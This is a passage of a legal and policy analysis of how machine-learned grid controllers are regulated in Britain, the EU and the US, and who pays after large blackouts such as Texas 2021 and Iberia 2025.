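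Ofgem said in June that it would consult formally in early 2027 if the case for guidance was strong. By mid-November 2026 it had already published the consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, which proposes good practice guidance.

Guidance of this kind would encourage companies to test their AI before use, monitor it afterwards and keep records that an outsider could examine. It would not require them to obtain a certificate, meet a safety integrity level, install a fallback controller or seek approval for a retrained model. Ofgem said in June that it was not proposing new legal requirements and that any guidance would complement the existing rules. That position is defensible while TS 22440 remains unfinished, because a compulsory certificate would have to rest on requirements that nobody has agreed. But, as with the existing guidance, Ofgem could not directly penalise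 a company that ignored the new advice.

Assurance by individual companies would also miss some of the risk. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy that responded to the June call, pointed to patterns across firms that share models or suppliers, which no single firm can see. Ofgem could find shared models by asking every licensed load controller which vendor and model version it uses, which would cost far less than certifying the software.

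## AI and cybersecurity laws that apply to grid control

The EU AI Act will require much of this evidence, but only for software it classes as high-risk. On the European Commission's current reading, few learned grid controllers would qualify. The high-risk rules for electricity don't apply until 2 December 2027, and the United States has no equivalent.

### The test for high-risk grid software

Annex III, point 2 of the Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating certain infrastructure, including electricity supply. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the firm that uses the system. For grid software, the provider is usually the vendor, and the deployer is the plant owner, aggregator or network operator. A utility that builds a controller for its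 own use is both provider and deployer.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Most learned controllers meet this definition, but a conventional droop controller does not, because an engineer wrote its rule. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 exclude some programs that use machine learning only to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. The vendor of a neural network that imitates optimal power flow might rely on this exclusion, even if the network sets the output of real power stations.

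The program must also be a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the definition in July 2026. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to protect people's health and safety, or property, by preventing or reducing a danger. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property.

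Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the original Act, is narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A voltage controller, unlike a fire alarm, fits this description badly because a grid can't run without voltage control.

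The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the recital closely. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against events that would physically harm people or property, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs staff or improves efficiency doesn't count. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm.

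The Commission adds that the software is high-risk only if a member state has identified the company using it as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system falls outside the rules when any other company uses it. This condition is open to challenge because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and that definition covers any asset necessary for an essential service, whether or not a government has identified the owner as a critical entity.

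The condition is also awkward for vendors, who must classify a product before selling it and may not know which customers are critical entities. The Commission responds that vendors can voluntarily meet the high-risk requirements, and that critical entities can demand compliance in their contracts without revealing their status.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A provider can't obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to approve each output. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than the exemption allows.

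### Four kinds of grid software

| Software | Is it an AI system? | Is it a safety component under the Commission's draft? | Main argument for the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Yes, unless it uses very simple statistics | No | A bad forecast could leave the grid short of reserve |
| Voltage controller | Yes, if learned | Unclear | It protects equipment, but the grid also needs it for normal operation |
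| Aggregator's battery dispatcher | Yes, if learned | Probably not, if it only trades | A large fleet that switches together could cause load shedding |
| Protection relay | Only if a learned model decides when to trip | Yes | A conventional backup relay might prevent the harm |

The demand forecaster is the clearest case, because the Commission lists demand forecasting among its examples of software that is not high-risk. The Commission also treats a program that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes as not high-risk. It accepts that errors in those forecasts could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but finds no direct link to harm.

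The Omnibus makes that reasoning less secure, as the Commission published its draft in May, before legislators signed the amendment. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, but Article 6(1b) re-includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Most forecasting systems should probably stay outside the high-risk category, since reserves and control-room staff can prevent a bad forecast from causing a blackout. A system that sends its forecasts directly to an automatic dispatcher is harder to exclude. The Commission would treat linked AI systems as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

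The voltage controller is the most difficult case, because none of the Commission's electricity examples operates grid equipment. The closest comparison is a system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic, which the Commission considers high-risk. By the same reasoning, a controller that keeps voltage below the level that damages equipment should also qualify as high-risk. This should hold even if, as a vendor could argue, protection relays would disconnect the equipment before any damage occurred. Disconnections of that kind spread the Iberian blackout, and they can leave millions of people without power.

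The vendor's description of the product also affects the answer. A vendor could sell the same neural network as a way to reduce energy losses or as a way to keep voltage within safe limits, and only the second description mentions safety. Article 6(1b) makes relabelling less useful because the provision depends on what would happen if the controller failed.

An aggregator's dispatcher that only buys and sells power looks like performance optimisation. If it also provides frequency response, it helps to prevent load shedding, so the aggregator can't easily argue that the dispatcher's purpose is solely commercial. The dispute is then over whether losing electricity counts as physical harm. The Commission's draft separates the availability of a service from the physical integrity of infrastructure. But it also explains that the rules address failures that could endanger lives on a large scale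 and disrupt ordinary economic activity, and a 2.4 GW swing in battery output might do both.

The Commission includes aggregation and demand response among the electricity services whose providers can be designated critical entities. But an aggregator that no government has designated would fall outside the high-risk rules, however many batteries it controls. Britain's 300 MW threshold for stricter cybersecurity duties is crude, but it does depend on the size of the fleet.

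A relay that uses a learned model to decide when to disconnect a line is the clearest safety component of the four. If AI only proposes the relay's settings and an engineer tests them before use, the vendor could argue that the AI is doing preparatory work.

The Commission's examples of anomaly detection are hard to reconcile. A program that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if its purpose is to support decisions about grid stability, but not if its purpose is to find anomalies for a human operator to check. A program that warns the control room of an impending outage is not high-risk either. Yet the Commission also states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page on the AI Act Service Desk repeats the examples without resolving the conflict.

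The guidelines will not be binding. The general principles chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that national authorities will use the guidelines as a benchmark. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

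Some equipment could instead qualify through EU product safety law. For example, wind turbines are machines, and EU machinery law requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. The Omnibus moved the AI requirements for machinery into that law, where they should apply by 2 August 2028. It also provides that radio interference and similar risks that don't affect health and safety are not enough on their own for a product to meet the third-party assessment condition, which should reassure manufacturers of home batteries and chargers with wireless connections.

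### Dates and existing systems

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including grid software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk under product safety law have until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the harmonised standards, the one on quality management.

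Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product type, so a vendor that lawfully sells one learned relay in November 2027 can keep selling identical relays afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. The European Union has not specified whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Retraining might change when the relay trips without changing its architecture, so a vendor that treats every retrained version as the same design takes a legal risk. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect some state-owned network operators.

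### Duties of the provider and deployer

The provider of a high-risk controller must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the controller against metrics chosen in advance. It must manage the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the controller to record events automatically. It must also make the controller robust against errors. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this, and a fallback controller would be an obvious choice.

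The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the controller and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act requires a design that lets those people intervene or stop the system, but it doesn't require them to approve every action. This makes the oversight requirement workable for a controller that acts every four seconds, although stopping the system helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

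Providers of grid software covered by Annex III assess it themselves, without approval from an outside certifier, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. It must also register the system with a national authority. This procedure is much weaker than the independent review that the American standard for remedial action schemes requires. A vendor could offer a learned relay for sale in Europe after reviewing only its own evidence, though a network operator could still refuse to buy it.

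The Act also requires the provider to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities immediately, and no later than two days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

If engineers restored supply ten hours after a blackout, the provider might argue that the disruption wasn't "irreversible" and that the two-day reporting limit didn't apply. Waiting to report would be unwise, because investigators may later find a death or permanent damage, and the Act allows an incomplete initial report.

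Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* explains that one event can trigger duties under several laws. Under the resilience directive, a critical entity that loses an essential service must normally send a first notification within 24 hours, whether or not AI was involved. The AI Act limits duplicate reporting where the provider already has equivalent duties under another EU law. This would help a network operator that built its own controller more than an outside vendor.

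National authorities supervise AI in critical infrastructure and can impose fines for breaches of these duties. For large companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act doesn't entitle people who lose power to compensation, though a breach might help a claimant under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

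A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although the contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Retraining counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A provider can therefore approve a range of changes in advance. The provider of a learned relay might allow monthly retraining on new fault records, as long as the inputs stay the same and each version passes the same test of 5,000 simulated faults. A network operator that retrained the relay within those limits would remain a deployer. If the operator added a new input that affected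 the relay's accuracy, it would probably become the provider.

This handles retraining better than the European connection rules do, because the parties can agree beforehand which updates need a new assessment. It could even work for a controller that keeps learning in service. The weakness is that the provider sets the range and then assesses its own choice.

The Omnibus also clarified the original vendor's duties when a deployer becomes the provider of a system. The vendor is no longer that system's provider, but it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

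That exception gives vendors a strong reason to disclaim high-risk uses. Suppose a vendor sells a demand forecaster with a manual that prohibits such uses, and a network operator connects it to a system that disconnects customers automatically. The operator would take on the provider's duties but have no right under this article to the information needed to fulfil them. The operator would have to secure that information in the purchase contract before connecting the forecaster.

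A provider that buys a model or component is in a stronger position, because it must have a written agreement with the supplier covering the information and technical access needed for compliance. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt.

### State and federal law in the United States

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, the deployer of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is sufficient. Most of the law aims to limit the state's power to restrict private use of computing.

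Montana's requirement applies when AI controls the infrastructure in whole or in part, so it could cover a voltage controller that the European Commission would leave outside the high-risk category. But the duty is much lighter than the European ones. It falls on the deployer rather than the vendor, and a utility can switch the controller on before it writes the policy. A missing or careless policy might still count against the utility if someone sued it after an outage.

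Other prominent state laws have little to do with grid control. Texas's 2025 AI law mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest general-purpose models. No federal statute appears to regulate learned controllers specifically. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure among developers, infrastructure owners and others.

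NERC's cybersecurity standards are binding and affect software updates. CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a record of the software on their more important control systems, and to authorise and document changes. A utility would be wise to treat a retrained model as such a change, although the required checks cover cybersecurity controls, not whether the new version regulates voltage properly. CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for managing security risks from vendors. Like NERC's other standards, both bind the utility and not the vendor.

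### Cybersecurity rules and responsibility for a controller

The EU's cybersecurity code for electricity, in force since June 2024, covers companies whose disruption by a cyberattack could affect cross-border electricity flows. National authorities identify these companies, which can include aggregators. The companies must then manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers. The code would be relevant if an attacker altered a controller's training data or installed a malicious update, but it would have little relevance if the vendor had trained the controller badly. Investigators would therefore need to establish early whether an attack had occurred.

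The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties directly on manufacturers of connected products. Since September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and most of their other duties, including security updates, apply from December 2027. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies those of the AI Act, but it must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight.

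In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies say people are responsible for functional safety and warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also advise infrastructure owners to ask vendors whether a product contains AI and to make sure they can disable it. The guidance creates no legal duties, but a court could consider it when deciding whether a network operator had taken reasonable care. An operator would struggle to blame the vendor alone if it didn't know its new voltage controller contained a neural network, or had no way to turn it off.

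## What operators have paid after earlier outages

Operators that break the rules on grid control can face fines, but people who lose power in an outage usually recover little or nothing. The reasons differ from place to place, as four large outages illustrate. Software or automatic controls played a part in each outage, but apparently none of them were learned controllers.

| Outage | Demand lost | Time to restore supply | Main payments by December 2026 |
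|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 14 August 2003 | 61,800 MW | Up to four days in parts of the US | $89.9 million to FirstEnergy's shareholders |
| Great Britain, 9 August 2019 | About 900 MW | Within 45 minutes | £10.5 million to a charitable fund |
| Texas, February 2021 | Up to 20,000 MW | About four days | No known court award to customers for the outage |
| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | About 31,500 MW | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | No general compensation; fines pending |

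### The alarm failure in Ohio

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's Ohio control room stopped working because of a programming error that appeared only when two processes used the same data at the same moment. The operators didn't know they had stopped receiving warnings. According to the US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a failed server after receiving an automatic message about it, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

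Over the next hour and a half, three heavily loaded lines sagged into trees and disconnected. A relay on a fourth line then responded to the overload as if it were a short circuit and disconnected that line too. Within minutes the failure spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The alarm software controlled no equipment, so a learned system that only advises operators could contribute to a blackout in the same way.

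The U.S.-Canada task force estimated that the 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. FirstEnergy paid no reliability penalty, because the industry's standards were voluntary until Congress changed the law in 2005. Its shareholders recovered more than the people who had lost power. In 2004 FirstEnergy settled shareholders' securities claims over the blackout, the company's accounts and a long shutdown at a nuclear plant for $89.9 million, and insurers paid about $72 million of that.

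A shopkeeper in New York had no contract with an Ohio utility, and New York's highest court had already limited claims by people without such a contract after the city's 1977 blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant had fallen on his building's dark basement stairs while going to get water, because the electric pump had stopped. He bought electricity from Consolidated Edison for his apartment, but his landlord bought it for the stairs. The court decided that the utility owed him no duty on the stairs, fearing that liability to everyone in a blacked-out city would have no manageable limit. A dissenting judge objected that the utility hadn't shown such claims would ruin it.

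Direct customers had a second obstacle, because a utility's tariff, the terms its regulator approves, often excludes liability for ordinary negligence. Consolidated Edison's did, so customers had to prove gross negligence. Food Pageant, a grocery chain, proved it after the 1977 blackout and won about $40,500 for spoiled food and lost business. The jury had heard that the utility's control room failed to shed load despite repeated warnings. The tenant in *Strauss* lost even though the courts had already accepted that Consolidated Edison was grossly negligent in the same blackout.

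Under that approach, most people outside Ohio would have lost a claim against FirstEnergy before a court considered how careless the company had been. Likewise, if a learned controller caused an outage across several utilities' areas, only customers of the utility that ran it could argue in court about how the controller was tested.

### The wind farm's controls in Britain

The British outage of 9 August 2019 is the closest of the four to a controller failure. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and protection equipment cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second. The voltage controls of the distant Hornsea One offshore wind farm, on the east coast, reacted to the brief voltage dip with growing oscillations. The farm's protection then shut down most of its turbines, cutting its output from 799 MW to 62 MW almost at once.

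The Little Barford gas power station also began to shut down, and many small generators disconnected. The initial losses came to almost 1,900 MW, but the system operator held only about 1,000 MW of fast reserve. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Software on some trains shut them down when frequency dropped below 49 Hz. About half of these trains needed a technician to restart them, and passengers spent hours on board.

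Hornsea's owner had installed corrected control software by the day after the outage. If a neural network had produced the same oscillation, its engineers might have had to retrain it, with no guarantee that the new version would work well in other situations.

The owners of Hornsea One and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into Ofgem's voluntary redress fund, which gives grants to energy charities. Two local networks belonging to UK Power Networks paid another £1.5 million because they had started reconnecting customers before the system operator told them to. Ofgem did not fine the system operator.

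These payments were sizeable compared with the value of the electricity that customers lost. British energy policy has often valued lost supply at about £17,000 per MWh. On that measure, losing 900 MW for half an hour, or 450 MWh, is worth about £7.7 million, excluding the disruption to the railways. But the people who had lost power had no claim on the fund, and the companies paid without a formal enforcement decision that a claimant could have used in court.

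Britain's standard payments didn't help either. Under the 2019 rules, a household received £75 if a fault on the local distributor's network cut its power for 12 hours in normal weather (the amounts have since risen). This outage lasted less than an hour and began outside the distributors' networks. Standard payments are useful after a storm because nobody has to prove negligence, but they depend on how long an outage lasts rather than how much harm it does. Households would not normally receive them if a learned controller disconnected a million homes for 40 minutes.

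A business that wanted more would have had to sue for negligence, and English law restricts such claims to certain kinds of loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's digger cut the cable to a Birmingham factory, which lost power for more than 14 hours. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory would have made a £400 profit on it. The Court of Appeal awarded both sums. It refused another £1,767 for four batches that the factory couldn't start during the power cut, because that was pure economic loss, meaning it didn't result from damage to the factory's property.

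Under the same rule, a bakery could claim for a ruined batch of bread but not for sales lost during the hour its tills were off. To recover for the bread, it would still have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. The Electricity Act 1989 also allows distributors to require reasonable terms limiting their liability for economic loss caused by negligence.

Germany gives low-voltage customers a better chance of compensation but caps the amount. If an interruption damages a customer's property, the law presumes that the network operator was negligent unless the operator proves otherwise. Compensation for ordinary negligence is capped at €5,000 per customer, and there is also a limit for the whole event, which rises with the number of customers on the network to a maximum of €40 million. If an outage damaged the property of 1.1 million customers and all of them claimed more than their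 share of that maximum, they would receive about €36 each. The individual cap does not apply to property damage caused by gross negligence or intent, but the limit for the event is lifted only if the harm was intentional.

Britain's longer-lasting response was to change the connection rules. Ofgem thought Britain had relied too much on generators certifying their own compliance, according to National Grid ESO's *The Serviced Grid Code* (2023). A proposed code change, GC0141, would have required an independent engineer to review every simulation report a generator submitted as evidence, and would have required generators to confirm their compliance every five years. Ofgem instead approved one of at least 14 alternatives. These varied on whether a plant needed an independent engineer, and on whether its owner had to reconfirm compliance every five years, report only material changes or do neither.

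The change took effect on 5 January 2023, almost three and a half years after the outage. Independent review would be valuable for a learned controller, since the reviewer could choose test cases the vendor hadn't trained for. A five-year check would add much less if the vendor retrained the controller every month.

### The winter storm in Texas

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants and gas equipment across Texas while demand for heating soared. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered the network companies to shed load and remained at its highest emergency level for four days. The storm and the outages killed about 246 people. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that some estimates of the damage exceed $300 billion.

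Automatic protection affected which customers stayed without power. Network companies reserve some circuits for automatic load shedding and can't switch these off by hand except as a last resort. The plaintiffs allege that too many customers were on these circuits. That would have left fewer circuits to share the outages, so some homes went without power for days instead of taking turns. The plaintiffs also allege that the companies cut power to gas facilities that were supplying power stations, despite a warning of this danger a decade earlier.

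More than 31,600 people and businesses have sued more than 220 companies over the outages during Winter Storm Uri. *Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims* (Curriden, 2026) reports that by February 2026 no case had a trial date and no witness had been deposed. Insurers also sued on behalf of 287,000 customers to recover their payouts to homeowners. The trial judge dismissed the claims against gas producers and electricity retailers, and the remaining defendants each had a different defence.

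ERCOT relied on sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from many civil claims. ERCOT is a private non-profit corporation, but in 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that it had immunity because it provides an essential government service. In March 2026, a bankruptcy judge applied the immunity even to a claim of gross negligence brought on behalf of a failed electricity retailer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Operator Immune From Entrust Gross Negligence Suit* (2026). If ERCOT let an untested neural network dispatch power stations, it could probably rely on the same immunity.

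The generators argued that they owed the public no duty. They sell power into a wholesale market and have no contracts with the homes that use it. An appeals court accepted this argument in December 2023. On 27 March 2026 the state Supreme Court refused to hear the plaintiffs' appeals and gave no reasons (Curriden, 2026, *SCOTX Ends Winter Storm Uri Litigation Against Power Generators*). The law firm Troutman (2026) describes the surviving ruling as finding that generators had no common-law duty to supply homes or businesses directly. The reasoning resembles that in *Strauss*, but it applies more widely because a modern electricity market puts other companies between almost every generator and the people who use its power.

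The Texas Lawbook reports that in 2024 an appeals court dismissed ordinary negligence claims against the remaining defendants, the network companies, but held that their tariffs allowed claims of gross negligence and intentional nuisance. The companies appealed, and the Supreme Court of Texas decided the case, *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC*, on 27 June 2025.

The court ended the nuisance claims because the nuisance was the cold, which the companies had not created. It found the gross negligence claims inadequate as written but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. It did not decide whether the companies owed any duty, or whether the tariff's clause on events beyond their control protected them.

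Gross negligence in Texas has two parts:

1. Seen from the company's position at the time, its conduct must have involved an extreme risk, taking account of both the probability and the size of the harm.
2. The company must actually have known about the risk and gone ahead with conscious indifference to other people's safety.

The second part is harder to prove. The Supreme Court of Texas noted that network companies must follow ERCOT's instructions by law and had to cut power very quickly. Courts presume that a company was not consciously indifferent if it followed guidelines that plausibly required what it did. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the companies could have reduced the harm while obeying the rules, and chose not to.

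The plaintiffs filed revised claims in January 2026, accusing the companies of deliberately choosing not to plan adequately for such weather. The companies intended to challenge the revised claims, which do not appear to have gone to trial by early December. Other claims are still failing. *Court tosses investment firm's Winter Storm Uri claims* (Davidson, 2026) reported on 4 December that an appeals court had dismissed the case of a firm formed to acquire and pursue claims over the storm.

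Contract claims have been more successful. In July 2026, a judge ordered CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, to pay nearly $400 million to two gas suppliers for fuel it had bought during the storm, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge rules against CPS Energy* (2026). Curriden reports an estimate that companies in the storm litigation had paid outside law firms between $400 million and $480 million.

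### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The final expert report appeared on 20 March 2026. Besides the oscillations and gaps in voltage control already mentioned, ENTSO-E lists rapid reductions in output, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and uneven stabilising capabilities. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's phrase "perfect storm of multiple factors", a key one being the grid's inability to control overvoltage.

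The automatic controls at many solar and wind farms made this harder because they kept reactive power at a fixed proportion of the plant's output, regardless of voltage. At a typical setting, a plant generating 100 MW might absorb 20 Mvar of reactive power, which helps to hold voltage down. If it cut its output to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10 Mvar, and voltage would rise. Many of these plants were using the mode that Spanish rules expected, so their owners might be able to argue that they had followed the rules. A similar argument helped the Texan network companies.

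According to a briefing by the Expert Panel (2026), the report provides a technical analysis of the events and their causes. It does not determine who must pay. The system operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), claims the report shows that no cause was attributable to the operator. This claim is hard to reconcile with the report's list of causes, which includes gaps in voltage control, because keeping voltage within limits is partly the system operator's job.

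Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened a first group of penalty cases on 17 April 2026, including one against Red Eléctrica, and announced more a week later (CNMC, 2026). Some of the later cases concern similar breaches that the regulator did not directly link to the blackout. According to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*, the regulator holds that the facts behind the cases don't by themselves establish what caused the blackout. A company could therefore pay a fine and still deny in court that it was responsible for anyone's losses.

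In June, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at €558 million. The first fines will be much smaller. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the regulator had calculated them, all for minor infringements, and was preparing to send them to the companies. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a minor infringement at €600,000.

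The three cases in the most serious category concern Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the utility Iberdrola and the nuclear operator ANAT. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 but is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, cut Red Eléctrica's performance incentive for 2025 by 84% because of its heavy use of gas plants to stabilise the grid and errors in its forecasts (Economía Digital, *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas*, 2026). Such an incentive can make an operator pay for poor forecasting software without anyone proving that the software caused an outage. In October the regulator also reprimanded Red Eléctrica over coordination while it was restoring supply. It has warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration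 process (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026).

Compensation for customers is less advanced. In some Spanish regions, including Madrid, customers get automatic bill deductions after cuts of more than six hours, but El Cronista notes an exception for causes outside the local distributor's control. A failure of the national transmission system seems to fit that exception well. Customers with suitable insurance could claim on it, subject to its exclusions.

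Restarting the grid also costs money. In April, Spain's consumer council, the Consejo de Consumidores y Usuarios (2026), commented on a proposal for settling the costs of restoring and running the system on 28 and 29 April. The settlement allocates the system's own costs and does not compensate customers for losses such as a restaurant's spoiled food.

The Portugal Post's *Portugal's €2 Billion Blackout Claims* reported that companies in Portugal with estimated losses of more than €2 billion were preparing claims. It warned that automatic compensation might not apply if the Portuguese regulator classified the blackout as extraordinary, in which case companies would have to sue. It gave 28 April 2026 as the deadline for claims. However, the deadline may depend on which country's law applies, because Portugal's Civil Code normally allows three years for negligence claims and Spain's allows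 only one.

The best-known court case between the companies is about reputation. Ara's *Iberdrola's legal battle against Redeia over the massive blackout is reignited* (2026) reports that a Madrid court agreed in February 2026 to hear Iberdrola's complaint that Redeia had competed unfairly by implying that Iberdrola was to blame for the blackout. Evidence from parliament may matter more to customers. A speaker told a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados that several companies had warned the system operator about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and on the morning it happened. Proof of this would help a claimant show that the operator knew of the danger.

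### The case for and against limited liability

Supporters of these limits argue that if a utility had to cover every loss, households would pay higher bills to insure factories. The utility charges everyone a similar rate per unit, even though an hour without power might cost one customer a few pounds and another a few million. A factory owner knows what an interruption would cost and can buy a generator or an insurance policy, while the utility has no practical way to find out each customer's potential loss.

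The Texas Civil Justice League, a business lobby, applied this argument to the storm cases. It told the Texas Supreme Court that a $10 billion award would move money from 23 million Texans to thousands of plaintiffs and their lawyers. That is about $435 from each of those Texans if the companies passed on the whole amount. The league also complained that the courts had by then cleared everyone else in the supply chain, leaving the network companies to face the lawsuit alone. Lord Denning made a milder version of the argument in *Spartan Steel*. He reasoned that most people put up with a power cut and try to make up the lost work the next day, and that the whole community should bear many small losses rather than one defendant bearing the total.

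That reasoning works well for an hour of lost sales but badly for a death from cold, which nobody can make up for the next day and which a household can't sensibly insure against. The League also assumed in its figure that customers would pay the damages. A regulator could refuse to let a company recover the cost of its gross negligence through bills, although investors might then demand a higher return for the risk.

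The main argument against the limits is that they give companies too little reason to be careful. Suppose a £5 million testing programme would reduce the yearly chance of a £4 billion blackout by half a percentage point, saving customers an average of £20 million a year. A company that expected to pay no more than £10 million after a blackout would save at most £50,000 a year on average, so liability alone would not justify the tests. Mikal Watts, who represents 6,000 of the Texan plaintiffs, told Curriden that by protecting the energy companies the court was "almost guaranteeing that this will happen again and again".

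Regulators can supply some of the missing incentive through fines and new rules, such as the weather standards Texas introduced for power plants after the storm. But fines don't compensate anyone, and the early Spanish cases suggest they can be small compared with the damage.

Full liability has drawbacks too. California holds utilities responsible for wildfires that their equipment starts, even without negligence, and such claims drove Pacific Gas and Electric into bankruptcy in 2019. The company later agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with fire victims. It also began cutting power to hundreds of thousands of customers at a time in dry, windy weather to keep its lines from starting fires. An operator with unlimited liability for a learned controller might likewise refuse to use one that was safer than its existing equipment, because a failure of the old equipment would be easier to defend.

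Limits on liability for purely financial losses therefore seem reasonable where a regulator can impose serious penalties and customers get automatic payments. The case for limiting claims for death and injury is much weaker. ERCOT's immunity from claims of gross negligence is the hardest rule to defend, because it protects the organisation with the most control over the grid even when that organisation ignores a danger it knows about.

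### Whether using an untested controller is gross negligence

Using an untested learned controller could be gross negligence, but most careless uses probably wouldn't qualify. No court appears to have decided the question. The answer would depend on what the controller could do, what the operator knew and what precautions the operator took.

Suppose a Texas grid company lets a neural network choose which circuits to disconnect during a shortage. Its engineers have warned that the model sometimes cuts off hospitals in simulations of very cold weather, but managers switch it on before winter without a trial or a fallback controller. If patients died as a result, their families would have a strong case because the company knew about a serious danger and had a cheap way to avoid it.

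At the other extreme, a company might run the controller in shadow operation for a year, limit its actions and keep a fallback controller ready. If the controller then failed in a combination of conditions that nobody had tested, the company would not be grossly negligent, and might not be negligent at all. In the most likely case, which falls between these extremes, a company relies on a vendor's test results from a different network without checking whether they apply to its own. That may well be careless, but a tariff that excludes liability for ordinary negligence would protect the company unless it knew that the difference was dangerous.

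The requirement of extreme risk excludes many cases. Texas courts have generally looked for a likelihood of serious injury, so a remote possibility isn't enough. A controller with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $10 billion blackout has an expected cost of $10 million a year, yet a court might well call the risk remote. Limiting the controller's output would make a finding of extreme risk less likely still. Because such a limit is also one of the best safety measures, operators have both a legal and a safety reason to adopt it.

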